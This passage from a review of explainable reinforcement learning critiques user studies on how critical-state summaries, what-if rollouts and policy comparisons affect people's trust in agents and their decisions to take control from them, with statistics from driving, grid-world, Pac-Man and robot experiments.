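In B2 on the small grid, where the four action values are 7, 6, 5 and −11, the score is the highest value minus the average, or 7 − 1.75 = 5.25. The program grouped the most critical tenth of 10,000 recorded time steps into ten clusters and showed the highest-scoring state from each, to avoid showing ten versions of the same scene.

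Participants then looked at new traffic scenes and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to take control from each policy. In seven of the scenes, the car's next action mattered. People who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups, one of which had watched each policy drive for a minute, showed no significant difference.

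Trust ratings leaned towards the better policy after critical states, and less consistently after the minute of driving, but the differences were not statistically significant. Asking only about trust would have missed the effect on people's willingness to take control.

This is the only experiment here in which people saw a rollout of both a better and a worse agent and then said how much they would rely on each. The rollout didn't help them, but it was a recording of ordinary driving, not a what-if rollout. Huang and colleagues don't report how many time steps fit into a minute, so it is unclear whether viewers saw either car crash. A what-if rollout could have started in one of the simple situations where the worse policy failed, but nobody tested that.

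The success of the critical states also needs some qualification, because people who saw them were less inclined to take control from the worse policy as well as the better one. The worse policy was known to fail in two of the test scenes, where relying on it more could have caused accidents. The main analysis pools all seven scenes, so it can't show whether people would have taken control in the right ones. It also treats 840 ratings as independent apart from each person's general readiness to take control, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Participants in the study never actually had to take control.

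In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Huang and colleagues showed 72 people hand-picked critical states from the video game Pong. Participants who saw the paddle make a wrong move rated the policy much lower than those who saw only correct moves. But ratings did not fall significantly when the set left out one kind of critical situation, a sign that the policy hadn't learned it was critical. Participants mostly overlooked the omission, and viewers of what-if rollouts would probably also fail to notice that a dangerous situation was missing.

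### Accepting or rejecting an update

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, October 2025) comes closest to testing how what-if rollouts affect reliance. It asked people to improve an agent on a small grid with lava and coloured balls, some of which added points and some of which subtracted them. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The program then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. Participants knew that the new policy could be worse than the old one.

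The researchers kept 280 of their 308 recruits. Three of the four groups saw the old and new policies play side by side and decided whether to accept the update. These groups differed only in the starting board, which was either the one on which participants had given their corrections, a random one, or the one on which the two policies' scores differed most. These demonstrations are effectively changed-start rollouts, except that each pair compares two policies from one start instead of one policy from two starts. The fourth group saw no demonstration and had to accept every update.

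| What people decided | Board used for the corrections | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates judged correctly, across 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Helpful updates judged correctly, on the correction board only | 89.8% | 77.7% |

People who saw only the familiar board accepted most of the harmful updates. The 31-point difference in the top row is convincing (p = 0.0002). The test seems to count each decision separately, but each person probably faced only one or two harmful updates, so correcting for repeated decisions by the same person would change little. The familiar board was better for judging whether a helpful update had improved play on that same board, but this is a much narrower question.

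At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next round, for a bonus that depended on the score. Those who had seen the largest differences chose the agent more often than those who had seen random boards (one-tailed p = 0.02), and slightly but not significantly more often than the other two groups. This alone doesn't show that their trust was well calibrated, since their agents were also the best on average. But within this group, people who chose the agent had better agents than people who chose to play themselves (p = 0.006). Solomon and colleagues found no such difference in the other groups.

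That is decent evidence of calibrated reliance among people with money at stake. But the study reports no test of whether the link between quality and reliance was stronger in this group than in the others, and a result can be significant in one group and not in another by chance. Each person also decided about only one final agent, which their own earlier choices had helped select. The right decision depended on whether the agent would outperform that particular person. Participants on average thought they were better players than their agents, and if they were right, many of those who chose to play the game themselves made the right choice.

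To find the board with the largest difference, the display also needed the true scoring rule, the same one that the researchers used to define a better policy. A developer often lacks such a rule, or has one that leaves out what users care about. Showing the board with the largest difference can also mislead users. If a new policy scored 1 point more on 17 boards and 10 points less on the eighteenth, it would be better on average, but the display would show the one board where it did worse.

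Participants were, on average, about equally satisfied with all three displays, so you couldn't tell from their satisfaction which one worked best. People who saw the familiar board agreed more strongly that the demonstrations showed how their feedback had changed the agent. They were right, but this didn't help them reject bad updates.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) introduces a related display that is closer to a forced-action rollout. One agent plays while the program checks what a second agent would do in the same state. When their actions differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps, then the program returns to the saved state and continues. The clips show both continuations at once. In a test with Frogger, people picked the better agent significantly more often with these clips than with separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. But the better agent may still not be good enough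 to use. If one agent succeeds 30% of the time and the other 10%, a person who succeeds 60% of the time should use neither.

### Confidence in one's own answer

Towers and colleagues asked people how confident they were each time they identified a Ms. Pacman agent's goal. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Display | Unconfident or very unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
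|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips after similar moments | 38% of 37 | 49% of 92 | 55.9% of 213 | 60.3% of 58 |
| Reward forecasts | 35% of 88 | 33% of 132 | 36.9% of 149 | 35.5% of 31 |
| Next-action sentence | 33% of 51 | 29% of 129 | 29.7% of 172 | 20.8% of 48 |
| Saliency map | 18% of 97 | 25% of 115 | 23.8% of 143 | 24.4% of 45 |

(Each cell gives the share of correct answers and the number of answers at that level of confidence.)

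With the clips, confidence was a rough guide to accuracy. Answers were more accurate at each higher level of confidence, though few answers were at the lowest and highest levels. Even "very confident" answers were wrong four times out of ten. With the other displays, confidence was almost useless as a guide to accuracy. With the next-action sentence, "very confident" answers were the least accurate of all, but there were only 48 of them, so this may be chance.

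The differences between displays are more worrying. When people said they were "very confident", they were right about 60% of the time after a clip but only about 24% after a saliency map, which is no better than guessing. The study didn't attach percentages to the words, so nobody can calculate exactly how overconfident people were, but "very confident" can't sensibly mean both 60% and 24%. People did have some sense that clips were better. They were confident or very confident in 68% of their answers with clips and 47% with saliency maps. But they were also more confident with the next-action sentence than with the reward forecasts (55% compared with 45%), even though their answers with the sentence were less accurate.

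So a developer who acted only on conclusions they felt confident about would do fairly well with the clips and badly with the maps, and might not notice the difference. But the clips were recordings, not what-if rollouts. The result also concerns only people's trust in their own judgment, and nobody had to decide whether to use any of the agents.

### Trust after four failures

Singh and colleagues report that explanations increased trust in an agent that had trouble making coffee in all four kitchens. People who saw pictures of what the agent had expected reported more trust than those who didn't (p ≈ 0.034). But the study asked about trust only once, after the last kitchen, so we can't tell whether anyone's trust rose during the experiment.

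The increase makes sense if people were rating the pictures, because the pictures helped them find the causes of the failures. But if they were rating the agent, the ratings seem to have moved in the wrong direction. Both groups watched the same failures, and people who understood that moving a stove was enough to make the agent fail had good reason to rely on it less.

The wording of the trust questions suggests, but doesn't prove, that "the tool" meant the pictures rather than the agent. Singh and colleagues took their eight questions from a scale by Hoffman and colleagues and quote only one, "I am wary of the tool". An earlier version of the scale, printed in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), also has items about whether the tool is efficient and whether relying on it will give the right answers. The item about answers fits a diagnostic report better than an agent that fetches ingredients,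 since the agent doesn't give answers. Participants in the same experiment had also just rated the explanations, in satisfaction questions that referred to "error reports". But another item on the scale is about whether the tool can do the task better than a novice, which could easily refer to the agent, and Singh and colleagues' hypothesis was about trust in the agent.

A third possibility is that people were rating the agent and were partly right to trust it more. One of the eight items is about whether the tool's outputs are predictable. Someone who knows that the agent always goes to where the stove used to be can find it highly predictable but completely unreliable. Averaging the items hides this difference, so separate results for predictability and reliability would be more useful than the average.

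Singh and colleagues also used the scale too early. *Metrics for Explainable AI* recommends it for people with considerable experience of a system and advises against using it straight after an explanation, but their participants had spent about 15 minutes on four kitchens. Gyevnar and Towers complain that researchers in this field often adopt Hoffman's recommendations without a basis in survey design.

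### Robots that report on their own simulations

No published experiment seems to have shown people what-if rollouts of both good and bad agents and measured how much they actually relied on each. One may exist under another name in the large literature on driving and robots.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, did measure reliance on good and bad robots, but without showing any rollouts. Their simulated robot had to cross a grid with craters that ended the task. Before some tasks, it ran 100 simulations and reduced the results to a sentence, such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The 155 participants could drive the robot themselves or let it drive, and could switch at any time. The researchers measured reliance as

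(robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

which runs from −1 for someone who always drives to 1 for someone who never does. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person 10, the result is 0.5.

Conlon and colleagues report that these sentences brought people's trust into line with the robot's ability. Teams also failed significantly less often than when the robot gave no report, although people abandoned more tasks. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose only slightly, and neither change was significant. As in Huang's study, people's choices about control changed while their ratings hardly did. The sentences may have worked mainly as warnings about difficult maps because, as the paper describes the method, the simulations used the robot's proper policy even for robots that would then choose half their moves at random.

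If a program generates rollouts with a world model instead of a simulator, viewers may also trust an agent too much because the rollouts flatter it. *DreamTrue* (2026), a robotics paper from October, compared generated videos of two-armed robots with what happened in a simulator. For the existing world models it tested, the success rate that people saw in the videos followed the line

apparent success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

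A viewer who believed the older models' videos would expect a robot that succeeded 90% of the time to succeed about 91% of the time, and one that succeeded 10% of the time to succeed about 18% of the time. These models tended to show completed tasks when the robot had in fact failed to grasp the object. The paper's own model nearly removed this bias.
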